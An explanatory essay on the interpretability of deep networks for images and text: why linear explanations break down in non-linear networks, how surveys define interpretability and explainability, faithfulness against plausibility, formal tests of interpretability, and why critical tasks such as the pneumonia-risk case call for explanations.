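# Interpretability of deep learning for images and text: what it means and why critical tasks call for explanations

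## Why decisions made by deep networks are hard to follow

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. Engineers collect inputs with known answers, such as photographs labelled with the animal in each, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the program's outputs match the answers. The resulting program is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. "Deep" refers to the number of layers.

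Deep networks sort photographs, translate documents, read medical scans and write text. In many of these uses a mistake does little harm, but in a critical task, such as looking for tumours, scoring a loan application or steering a car, a wrong output can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or safety. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* that networks are not guaranteed to make faultless predictions on such tasks, and that people naturally demand reasons for decisions made about them.

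Interpretability broadly means how well a person can understand a model or its outputs, though surveys of the field define it in conflicting ways. The difficulty of interpreting deep networks is clearest when they are compared with a model that is easy to interpret.

### The linear model

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a model that takes two inputs, income in tens of thousands of dollars and number of missed payments. The model multiplies income by 2 and missed payments by −3, then adds the results. These multipliers are its weights. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has missed one payment has the input (4, 1). Income contributes 2 × 4 = 8, the missed payment contributes −3 × 1 = −3, and the score is 5.

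Those two contributions add up to the exact score, so they explain it completely. They also show the applicant how the score would change with different inputs. With no missed payment it would have been 8, and with double the income it would have been 13. This works because the model is linear. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the two conditions for linearity: f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and f(cx) = c·f(x) for any constant c. Each input therefore affects the score in proportion to its size, regardless of the other inputs.

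The contributions 8 and −3 are a local explanation because they explain a single output, the one for this applicant. The weights 2 and −3 apply to every applicant, so they are a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour as a whole. A person can also follow a decision tree globally, since it is a fixed sequence of yes-or-no questions. The distinction matters even in a model this simple, because weights and contributions can rank the inputs differently. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) imagine a model that predicts capital after ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000, even though the second has by far the larger weight. An investor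 would use the weights to decide where to put the next dollar and the contributions to see where the final capital came from.

### What a deep network changes

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, begins exactly as the lender's model does, with a weighted sum of its inputs, usually plus a constant. It then passes the sum through a non-linear step. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Adding that one step to the lender's model gives the following scores for the same applicant:

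| | Linear model | Same model with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Income 4, missed payments 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Income set to 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Missed payments set to 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the linear model, removing income lowers the score by 8 points and removing the missed payment raises it by 3, which matches their contributions. With ReLU, removing income lowers the score by only 5, since the score cannot drop below zero, while removing the missed payment still raises it by 3. The two effects, +5 for income and −3 for the missed payment, now add up to 2, but the score they are supposed to explain is 5.

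The effect of income now also depends on the other input. A raise from $10,000 to $15,000 adds a point to the score of an applicant with a clean record, but leaves the score at zero for an applicant who has missed one payment.

Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this for attribution methods, which extend the linear example to deep networks by scoring each part of the input for its contribution to the output. Ideally, the scores of any group of inputs would add up to the change in output when that group is removed. None of the five methods they studied meets this standard for every group unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot capture how inputs act together. How much this matters varies. A very shallow network that they trained to judge film reviews was nearly linear, with each word contributing independently of context, and there all five methods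 agreed.

Decisions made by deep networks are hard to follow because each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A change in one input can spread through every later layer, and whether it passes through a given neuron depends on all the other inputs. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, has 62 million parameters (weights and constants).

### How engineers train and test a network

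An algorithm sets those parameters; no one chooses them by hand. In the usual procedure, as Stein and Raidl describe it, the training data consist of inputs paired with correct labels. A loss function measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Engineers then try the network on a test set of examples kept out of training. If it labels 950 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, its held-out accuracy is 95%. If the network does badly, they train it again with different settings, and if it does well, they usually put it into use.

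Held-out accuracy measures how often a network is right on data like the test data. It doesn't show how the network reaches its answers, and the method can be very unlike a person's. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes two findings about networks with excellent test results. Szegedy and colleagues could change such a network's answer at will by altering an image in ways no person would notice. Nguyen and colleagues made pictures that look like white noise, and networks classified them as particular objects with 99.99% confidence.

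### From pixels to a class

A convolutional network, the standard design for image classification during the 2010s, starts from a grid of numbers, with three per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer slides filters across the image. Each filter is a small block of weights covering, say, 3 by 3 pixels, which takes 27 weights because each pixel has three values. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the value underneath and adds up the results. This yields a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. ReLU then sets the negative entries to zero, and a pooling step shrinks the map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The second layer slides its own filters over these maps, so it detects arrangements of the first layer's patterns. After many such layers, the network outputs a probability for each class, as *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional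 Neural Networks?* (2016) describes.

The patterns that the filters pick out are the network's internal features, which training produces without anyone specifying them. According to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), the first layer typically responds to edges at particular places and angles, the second to small arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of familiar objects and then to whole objects. Some features are surprisingly specific. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) reproduces images that strongly excite units in the middle of GoogleNet, another image classifier. These units seem to respond to pointy dog snouts, the tops of screws and bunches of fruit.

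*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, so one can't read the network as a diagram in which every neuron has a single label.

### From words to an output

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list that may contain thousands of numbers. Every layer adds two things to each token's vector. The first comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes how relevant the others are, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens. In "the river broke its bank", attention can carry information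 from "river" to "bank", which helps distinguish a riverbank from a financial bank. The second comes from a feed-forward block, which applies the same non-linear transformation to each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write text, the system picks one, appends it and repeats the computation. To classify a text, the network can end with a probability for each label instead.

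Since each layer only adds to what is already there, the final vector is a sum:

final vector = starting vector + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs

(This leaves out some rescaling steps.) The sum looks a lot like the lender's score, and Barez and colleagues consider this additive structure one reason transformers are comparatively easy to analyse. But here each term is the output of a non-linear step that took the earlier terms as input, so no term has a fixed effect of its own.

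### Pixels and words as units of explanation

Besides adding up, the lender's explanation was useful because it listed income and missed payments, which the applicant understands. Deep networks take in raw data, and a list of how much each input contributed is useful only if those inputs mean something to the reader.

Pixels are poor units for explaining a network's decision. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 of them, and a single pixel means nothing to a person. The same position may also fall on a dog's ear in one photograph and on the sky in another, so a pixel has no equivalent of the rule "missed payments count against you". Zhang and colleagues note that computer vision researchers therefore explain outputs in terms of image patches, or of visual concepts such as colours, textures, parts and objects. That helps, but someone has to choose the patches, and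 the choice affects the explanation. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and recorded how the output changed, only the larger squares gave a map that concentrated on the main subject.

Words are easier to use in explanations than pixels, because a text has far fewer of them and each already means something to the reader. Two problems remain. First, much of a word's effect depends on its neighbours. A beer review that Luo and colleagues reproduce calls the body "kind of heavy, but not thick", and a score for "thick" on its own would mislead anyone who did not also see "not". Second, the network converts words into vectors at the start, and from the first attention step onward the vector at the position of "thick" also carries information from elsewhere in the sentence. Luo and colleagues consider internal representations, in both text and images, extremely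 hard to relate to anything observable in the input.

### Why access to the parameters is not enough

In interpretability, a black box is a model whose route from input to output a person cannot follow, even with full access to its parameters. Outsiders may also be unable to check a decision because a company keeps its network secret, but that is a separate problem.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand that code. After training, researchers have every weight and can inspect any intermediate value. Yet nobody, they write, can say how the network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing at the weights and operations.

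Deep networks are hard to follow partly because their internal values don't have meaningful names. Marcus (2018) observes in *Deep Learning* that an ordinary programmer works with variables with names like "last_character_typed", whereas a network's developers can identify a value only by its position, as node i of layer j. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes the result as formally precise but "largely semantically unintelligible", meaning that one can calculate with every weight without being able to explain what the parts stand for or how they combine.

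Lillicrap and Kording think a deeper obstacle is that a trained network may have no short description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. No such set of rules is known for Go, and any short list leaves out most of what a strong player needs. They expect object recognition to be more like Go, because the visual world is full of particulars that do not reduce to principles. As evidence, they report that engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not make sense of even the shrunken versions. Failure to compress a network by the methods of 2019 does not prove that no better description exists, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing what trained networks do.

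They also suggest looking at training, arguing that people do understand how the network came about. Stein and Raidl are less sure. The rule for updating the weights is simple, but the result depends on the random starting weights, feedback between successive updates, and the particular training data. Even designers with complete access to the process often cannot explain what happens during it. A full account of training would also explain only how the network got its weights, while an applicant refused a loan wants to know how the network used those weights to assess her application. On that question, Barez and colleagues report in 2026 that methods for explaining the internal workings of networks still lag behind what the networks can do.

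## How surveys define interpretability for images and text

Many papers call their models interpretable but often mean different things by it. Lipton (2018) found in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that authors often made this claim without a definition or an argument, and that their reasons for wanting interpretability were diverse and sometimes in conflict. He concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas, which researchers need to separate before they can make progress. The surveys propose many definitions, and a system can be interpretable under one but not another.

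Two typical systems show where the definitions differ. One is a convolutional network that takes a chest X-ray and outputs a probability of pneumonia. A separate method then scores each pixel for its contribution to that output and draws the scores over the X-ray as a heatmap, called a saliency map. The other is a transformer that labels film reviews positive or negative. Here too, a separate method scores each word and highlights those with the highest scores. When the transformer labels "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" positive, the method highlights "superb". Both explanations are local, because each covers a single output. They are also post-hoc, because they are produced after training, for models that were not designed for people to follow their reasoning.

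### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divides ideas of interpretability into two groups. Transparency concerns how a model works. Post-hoc interpretability concerns what else people can learn from a model, whether or not they understand how it works, and includes heatmaps, explanations in words and comparisons with similar cases. Humans have post-hoc interpretability without transparency. They explain their decisions in words although nobody can follow the workings of their brains, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

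Lipton describes three forms of transparency. Simulatability applies to the model as a whole and requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Anyone can do this with the lender's model, which uses two multiplications and an addition. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, uses about ten billion operations per image. At one operation per second, a person would need more than 300 years. People may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time, but Lipton expects their limits to differ by only several orders of magnitude, which is not enough for a network of this size to qualify.

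A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A node in a decision tree, for example, might be labeled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns that such meanings can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. The X-ray classifier is not decomposable because its inputs are single pixels, which have no intuitive meaning on their own. The sentiment classifier's inputs are meaningful words, but its weights and internal vectors have no intuitive meaning.

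Algorithmic transparency applies to training. Training a linear model will provably reach a unique solution, even on new data, but there is no such guarantee for modern deep networks. Both classifiers therefore lack all three forms of transparency, though they have post-hoc interpretability.

Lipton points out that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so the type of model alone doesn't determine whether it is interpretable.

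### Explanations in understandable terms

Later surveys most often start from a broader definition. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". Both classifiers seem to qualify, since a doctor can look at a heatmap and anyone can read a highlighted word. But the definition depends on what an explanation is, and Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that a formal answer remains elusive. They also see no obvious way to compare models that are simple in different ways, such as one that uses few features and one that compares each case with a few typical examples. In their view, the field had been relying on people to recognise interpretability when they saw it.

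Zhang and colleagues try to make the terms "explanations" and "understandable terms" more precise. They say explanations should ideally be if-then rules, or at least contain the elements a person would need to build such rules. Understandable terms, they say, should come from knowledge of the task. In practice, these are words for text and patches or visual concepts for images.

By this standard, a heatmap is only an implicit explanation. It marks an area of the X-ray, and the doctor infers, perhaps without noticing, that the network reported pneumonia because it relied on the cloudy patch in the lower left lung. The highlighted word "superb" is a little closer to a rule because it is already in understandable terms, but the reader still has to decide whether the rule is "superb means positive" or "superb acting outweighs a thin plot". Zhang and colleagues rank explanations by how much they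 explain, from similar examples at the bottom, through attribution and descriptions of what internal neurons respond to, up to explicit rules. The heatmap and the highlighted word are both attribution, the second-weakest kind.

Zhang and colleagues disagree with Lipton about whether size limits interpretability. They count a very deep decision tree as interpretable, and also the source code of the Linux operating system, although it might overwhelm a developer. They care that the explanation is in the right form and the right terms, even if no one could work through it in their head.

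Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish interpretation from explanation. An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as the class "pneumonia", into a domain that people can make sense of. Images and text are such domains because people can view or read them, but abstract vector spaces are not. An image that maximizes the network's pneumonia output would be an interpretation of that class. An explanation is the collection of features in the understandable domain that contributed to the decision on one example. The paper's examples include heatmaps and highlighted text, so both classifiers come with explanations in this sense. Montavon and colleagues accept a heatmap of individual pixels, whereas Zhang and colleagues would want patches or concepts. The paper's stated aim is a functional understanding of the model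 rather than an understanding of its mechanism or algorithm.

### Interpretability against completeness

An explanation can be easy to understand and still describe the model badly. Gilpin and colleagues therefore judge explanations by their interpretability and completeness. Interpretability, in their narrower sense, is how well an explanation describes a system's internals in a way people can understand. Completeness is how accurately it describes the system's operation. An explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

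The two goals conflict. A list of every parameter and operation in the X-ray classifier would be complete but useless to a doctor. The heatmap is easy to understand, but it does little to help her predict what the network would output if the bright area were smaller or the same patch appeared in the other lung.

Explanations can also fall between these extremes. The LIME method, for example, alters one input many times, records the network's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. For the sentiment classifier, that linear model might use three words or thirty. With thirty, it would usually match the network more closely but be harder to read. Gilpin and colleagues recommend judging a method by how well it performs across the whole range from the simplest explanation to the most complete one, and they want users to be able to ask for more detail.

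Gilpin and colleagues reserve the word "explainability" for systems that are complete as well as interpretable, so an interpretable model need not be explainable. They insist on completeness because they consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations. They cite Herman's warning that people who rate explanations favour simple ones, and note that developers who rely on such ratings may build persuasive systems.

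### Causes and justifications

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". An observer can reach that understanding through an explanation, or through a model built so that its decisions are easier to understand in the first place. Under this definition, either classifier can be partly interpretable. If the heatmap correctly marks the area that produced the output, the doctor knows part of the cause, but not why that area raised the probability of pneumonia.

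Miller distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was made. Suppose a program attaches a note to the X-ray: "Pneumonia is likely because the lower left lung is cloudy." A radiologist may agree that this is an excellent reason for the diagnosis, but the network may have responded to something else. Keane and Kenny, who explain networks by showing similar training cases, take an older version of this distinction from Sørmo and colleagues, in which transparency means showing how the system reached its answer and justification means showing why the answer is good. Transparency in this sense concerns a particular answer, whereas Lipton uses the word for a property of the model or its training algorithm.

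Applied to the two classifiers, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | X-ray classifier with heatmap | Sentiment classifier with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton, transparency | No | No, although the inputs have meaning |
| Lipton, post-hoc interpretability | Yes | Yes |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Yes, if the doctor can read the map | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Partly: the doctor must name the area and supply the rule | Partly: the terms are right, but the reader supplies the rule |
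| Montavon and colleagues | Each output has an explanation | Each output has an explanation |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Interpretable but far from complete | Interpretable but far from complete |
| Miller | To the degree that the map reveals the cause | To the degree that the words reveal the cause |

A hospital that buys an "interpretable" classifier learns little from the label, because under the broader definitions, adding a heatmap is enough to make a classifier interpretable.

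### Faithfulness and plausibility

Luo and colleagues, who survey methods for language, adopt Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition but treat interpretability as measurable along several dimensions. Two of them apply directly to the heatmap. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Trustworthiness is how much users trust the explanation. Luo and colleagues note that Jacovi and Goldberg call this second dimension plausibility. A plausible explanation can look convincing without being faithful.

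Suppose the X-ray classifier has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Most of the pneumonia patients in its training data came from one ward, whose scanner prints a distinctive marker in the corner of the image, and the network relies on that marker. A heatmap highlighting the cloudy patch in the lung would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful heatmap would highlight the marker, and a doctor might dismiss it as a malfunction because it looks so implausible, even though only this heatmap would show her that the classifier is unsafe to use elsewhere. Luo and colleagues, following Jacovi and Goldberg, describe an explanation that wins trust without being accurate or faithful as a possible "worst-case scenario".

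Faithfulness is also easy to confuse with fidelity, a term Luo and colleagues take from Molnar for how closely a simpler model approximates the black box. A word-counting model that gave the same label as the sentiment classifier on 95% of reviews would have high fidelity, but it might base those labels on different words. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires assuming that models with similar outputs also compute them in similar ways.

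Building the explanation into the model does not guarantee faithfulness either. Luo and colleagues divide methods into post-hoc ones and in-built ones, which are part of the model. A decision tree is in-built because its structure is the explanation. They also count as in-built a network that writes a sentence of explanation while it makes its prediction, but the way it produces that sentence may be as opaque as the way it makes the prediction.

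Their other two dimensions are stability and comprehensibility. An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs, unless the inputs differ in a way that matters for the task. Comprehensibility is how well the user understands the explanation. Researchers can estimate it from the explanation's size, whether its individual features make sense, or how well people can predict the model's output after reading it. An explanation could do well on both dimensions without being faithful, like the heatmap that always lights up the lung.

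### The reader's part in the definition

Comprehensibility depends on the reader. Luo and colleagues observe that regression weights, which researchers have long called interpretable, mean something only to people who know what a regression is, while even non-experts can often follow a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the time a reader has also matters. Someone making a bedside decision needs an explanation she can absorb quickly, while a scientist or an investigator looking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on one. They also expect the kind of explanation people need to depend on its purpose, since justifying one decision requires a local explanation, while looking for bias across many decisions may require a global one.

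Some definitions of interpretability include the reader. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat explainability as an interactive process in which the recipient reaches understanding by using background knowledge to reason about what the explanation shows. *GFGE* (October 2026), which proposes a framework for relating explanation methods to one another, defines interpretability as how much meaningful understanding an observer can draw from an event, a model or someone's account of it. Two people may therefore take different meanings from the same heatmap. A radiologist might recognise the bright area as a common artefact, while a patient sees only that something is wrong with her lung. *GFGE* presents its definition as a working one, not as a measurement scale.

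*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) goes further for language models and rejects the idea that explainability is an extra output added to a chat system. A fluent explanation can imitate understanding without giving users a reliable way to find out what would change the answer. On this view, highlighting "superb" would explain little unless the reader could, for example, delete the word and see whether the label changes.

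By contrast, *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for studying the inside of deep networks, defines interpretability methods but not interpretable models. A method qualifies if it describes a system's computations in terms people can understand. This definition suits researchers, who can say they have a method without claiming that the whole network is now understandable, but a hospital cannot use it to decide whether a particular classifier is interpretable enough.

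### Interpretability and explainability in 2025 and 2026

Authors also disagree about whether interpretability and explainability mean the same thing. Miller equates them, as do Zhang and colleagues. Luo and colleagues usually do too, and report that machine-learning researchers tend to say "interpretability" while human-computer interaction researchers tend to say "explainability".

Recent surveys of language models often use "interpretability" for how models operate in general and "explainability" for why a model produced a specific output. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms this way. Under these definitions, studying the classifier's neurons would be interpretability, and highlighting "superb" would be explainability. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues,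 2025) similarly separates the inner workings of language models from individual predictions, using the disputed label "mechanistic interpretability" for the inner workings. But it also describes a traditional usage, in which "interpretability" applies to models simple enough to understand directly and "explainability" to secondary methods for models that are not.

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of how to trace the data behind language models, defines interpretability as how well the intended users can understand, with little mental effort, why a model produced a given output in the context of their task. The same highlighted words therefore help with interpretability in a survey from January 2026 and with explainability in one from May. The older confusion between causes and justifications also persists. Ziems and colleagues define explainability as a search for causal explanations,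 but a few sentences later they say it gives users a comprehensible justification for individual outputs.

The physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define the terms differently, using interpretability for a model's structure and explainability for its scientific content. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, because its form would be the same. Explainability requires a link between the model and what scientists already know. If a researcher finds that a filter in the X-ray classifier responds to bright curved edges, that part is interpretable. It becomes explainable once she can connect those edges to, say, fluid at the base of a lung. Gambhir and colleagues think explainability is generally impossible without any interpretability,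 because one must identify something in the model before relating it to existing knowledge.

They also hold that interpretability doesn't depend on data. *Machine Learning for Multi-messenger Probes of New Physics and Cosmology* (2026), a review published two months earlier, holds that interpretability always involves the data, and uses "transparency" for what doesn't involve the data. Anyone comparing results across these papers has to check how each one defines interpretability.

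### A test based on predicting the model

None of these definitions includes a procedure for deciding whether a model is interpretable. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to supply one in the workshop paper *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation. The central condition, inference equivariance, formalizes the idea that a user can correctly predict the model's output.

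A toy sentiment classifier has two inputs. The first is 1 if a review contains "good" and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for "not". The model outputs 1 only if "good" appears without "not". A translation turns these numbers into the user's terms, so an output of 1 becomes "positive" and 0 becomes "negative". The user also has a mental model, a rule for predicting the label from the translated inputs.

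There are now two routes from an input to a label in the user's terms. One is to run the model and translate its output. The other is to translate the input and apply the user's rule. Inference equivariance holds if the two routes always lead to the same label:

translate(model(x)) = rule(translate(x)), for every possible input x

Consider two users, one who thinks that "good" always means a positive review and one who thinks that it does so only without "not":

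| Review contains | Model's output, translated | Rule: "good" means positive | Rule: "good" without "not" means positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| "good" only | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| "not" only | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Both words | Negative | Positive | Negative |

The simpler rule is ruled out because it fails on the last row, but the other rule matches on every row. The condition requires only that the user can reason with at least one matching rule, so the model meets the condition for anyone who can handle a rule with an exception.

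With two inputs there are four cases to check. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion checks per second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years. A chest X-ray has far more pixels. Barbiero and colleagues name two further problems. Some translations distort the meaning of the model's variables, and a user may predict every output without understanding the model's internal behaviour. They conclude that predicting a model's outputs is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient, and they add a condition to address each problem.

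Information invariance limits the number of cases to check by requiring a much smaller set of variables that keeps everything in the input that is relevant to the output. If ten yes-or-no features were enough for the small image, there would be only 1,024 combinations to check. Barbiero and colleagues object that traditional attribution methods score the original pixels or words and do not guarantee that any smaller sufficient set exists, which leaves the check intractable. This objection applies to both the heatmap and the highlighted words.

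Concept-closure invariance requires the model's concepts, when translated into the user's, to apply to the same things. Translating "black" as the French "noir" is sound because both words describe the same objects, whereas translating it as "un" ("one") is not. If a variable in the X-ray classifier is labeled "cloudy lung", it should be active for the images that a radiologist would describe that way. Even a decision tree fails this condition if its questions are about individual pixels.

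Structural invariance requires the model to have a form that the user can reason about, so the same model can be interpretable to one person and not to another. Barbiero and colleagues consider a model whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is present. A student who thinks only in weighted sums cannot reproduce it, because an input in a weighted sum always pushes the score the same way, while here it must raise the score when the other input is absent and lower it when the other is present. A researcher who can also think in terms of thresholds can reproduce it with the score x₁ + x₂ − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when exactly one input is present and 0 otherwise.

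Barbiero and colleagues answer an objection they attribute to Murphy, that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability is possible because interpretability depends on the user and the task. Three of their four conditions refer to a particular user, so the same definition can give different results for different users. However, the theory takes the set of rules a user can reason with as given, and finding out what a real radiologist can reason with may be the hardest part of the test. The conditions are also still a hypothesis. Barbiero and colleagues accept that future research may uncover properties that need further conditions, and they call on researchers to show formally that existing standards of interpretability follow from these four.

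### A test based on explaining every part

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) argue in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that if regulators require an explainable model and the only standard is that people know one when they see it, nobody can audit the claim that a model is explainable. Their test is for inherent explainability, meaning that people can explain the whole model and not just individual outputs. An explanation must be accurate, its audience must understand it, and it must serve its purpose.

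For this test, the developer first draws the model as a graph, with a node for each input and operation and an edge wherever one feeds into another. The developer then divides the graph into parts and gives each part a hypothesis about what it does, with evidence for that hypothesis. Suppose one part of a medical model computes β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, with β₁ positive. The hypothesis might be that risk follows a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at age 50. The evidence is that the derivative, 2β₁(age − 50), is zero at 50 and the second derivative, 2β₁, is positive, which confirms a minimum. A patient can understand the hypothesis and leave the evidence to a statistician. Where the mathematics is too hard, developers can use experiments, such as removing the part and recording how the output changes.

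Merry and colleagues require an explanation for every node (structural coverage) and for every point where parts combine (compositional coverage). The second is needed because explaining each part does not explain how the model combines them. For example, if one part computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure, someone still has to explain whether the model adds the two risks, multiplies them or combines them in some other way.

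The requirement for compositional coverage qualifies the usual claim that linear models are interpretable. For a regression with five inputs, saying that five factors add up is a useful explanation. With 10,000 inputs, every weight still has a clear meaning, but saying that 10,000 factors add up helps almost nobody. Such a model would be usefully explainable only if its inputs fell into meaningful groups, such as demographics and laboratory results.

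Dense neural networks, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, pose an earlier problem because they have no obvious parts to explain. Merry and colleagues give the example of a tiny network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 1 output. Its 336 connections can be grouped into 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, possible parts. That is far too many to search blindly, though a sensible way to divide the network may still exist. Merry and colleagues present their test as sufficient but not necessary for explainability, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in some other way.

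A heatmap does not pass the test by itself either, since it is not a claim about how the model behaves. It can be evidence for such a claim, for instance that the classifier relies on the lower left lung. Passing the test does not make a model correct, because someone can accurately explain a model that is wrong about the world.

Merry and colleagues applied the test to PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use. They wrote an explanation for each of its 12 predictors, four more for how the predictors combine into groups such as demographics and biomarkers, and one for how the groups produce the final risk. One of these explanations is the hypothesis that each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7 to 8%. They drafted the explanations with generative AI and checked them by hand against the original publications.

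The example shows that the test is feasible for a model in clinical use. But PREDICT is a statistical model with named inputs that combine additively before a final conversion into a risk, so it is much closer to the lender's model than to an X-ray classifier. The test also leaves some room for the intuition it was meant to replace, since the intended audience decides which evidence is good enough. It is useful in practice because a developer has to state each claim about the model separately, which lets a regulator see which ones lack support.

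## Why critical tasks raise the demand for explanations

Most software that makes decisions does not explain them, and few people object. Doshi-Velez and Kim give ad servers, machines that sort post by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance systems as examples. They argue that a system can do without explanations if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well and tested the system so thoroughly in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections. Collision avoidance is highly critical, so high stakes alone do not create a need for explanations.

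### What the objective leaves out

Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanations to incompleteness, meaning that the formal statement of the problem leaves out something that matters. A network's loss and test score measure only what its engineers specified, so the network can score well and still be unfit for use.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. When a system combines several readings of a missile's position, the resulting estimate may be uncertain, but engineers can express that uncertainty as a number and reason with it. They can't do the same for a consideration that nobody thought to include.

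Safety requirements are often incomplete because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Similarly, a lender may want a fair classifier without being able to define fairness fully or foresee every bias in the data. Engineers sometimes optimise a stand-in for the real goal. For example, a clinical system might aim for low cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep taking the drugs. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, can also conflict in ways that nobody has fully worked out. In science, the goal is knowledge, which nobody knows how to write as a formula.

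An explanation helps because a person can compare the reasons for a system's output with what she knows to be important, including things she could not have listed beforehand. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe this as a fallback for criteria that researchers have not defined formally. Researchers have formal definitions for some kinds of privacy and fairness, so they can work on those directly without interpretability.

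Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, contrasts low-risk applications such as film recommenders with critical ones, which he thinks must give reasons for their outputs. Both kinds of system are trained on incomplete objectives. People don't always enjoy the films they click on, but a bad recommendation wastes an evening, and they notice it themselves. A diagnostic network learns to match the labels on archived scans, but the hospital wants it to recognise disease in next year's patients, and a good score on the archive doesn't guarantee that it will. A patient may not find out about a missed tumour until it is too late to treat.

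### A hidden fault in patient records

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The project compared models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model with one weight per input.

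Another method in the project produced rules that people could read. One was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because asthmatics usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the project's purpose was to decide whom to admit, and an asthmatic with pneumonia who stays at home is in much greater danger.

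The objective was to predict deaths among past patients, and it did not account for the care they had received. Held-out accuracy could not expose this problem because the test patients had received the same care, so learning the asthma rule would improve a model's score.

Caruana and colleagues say the neural networks had certainly learned the asthma pattern too, though they infer this from the data and don't report finding it inside the networks. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatics, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

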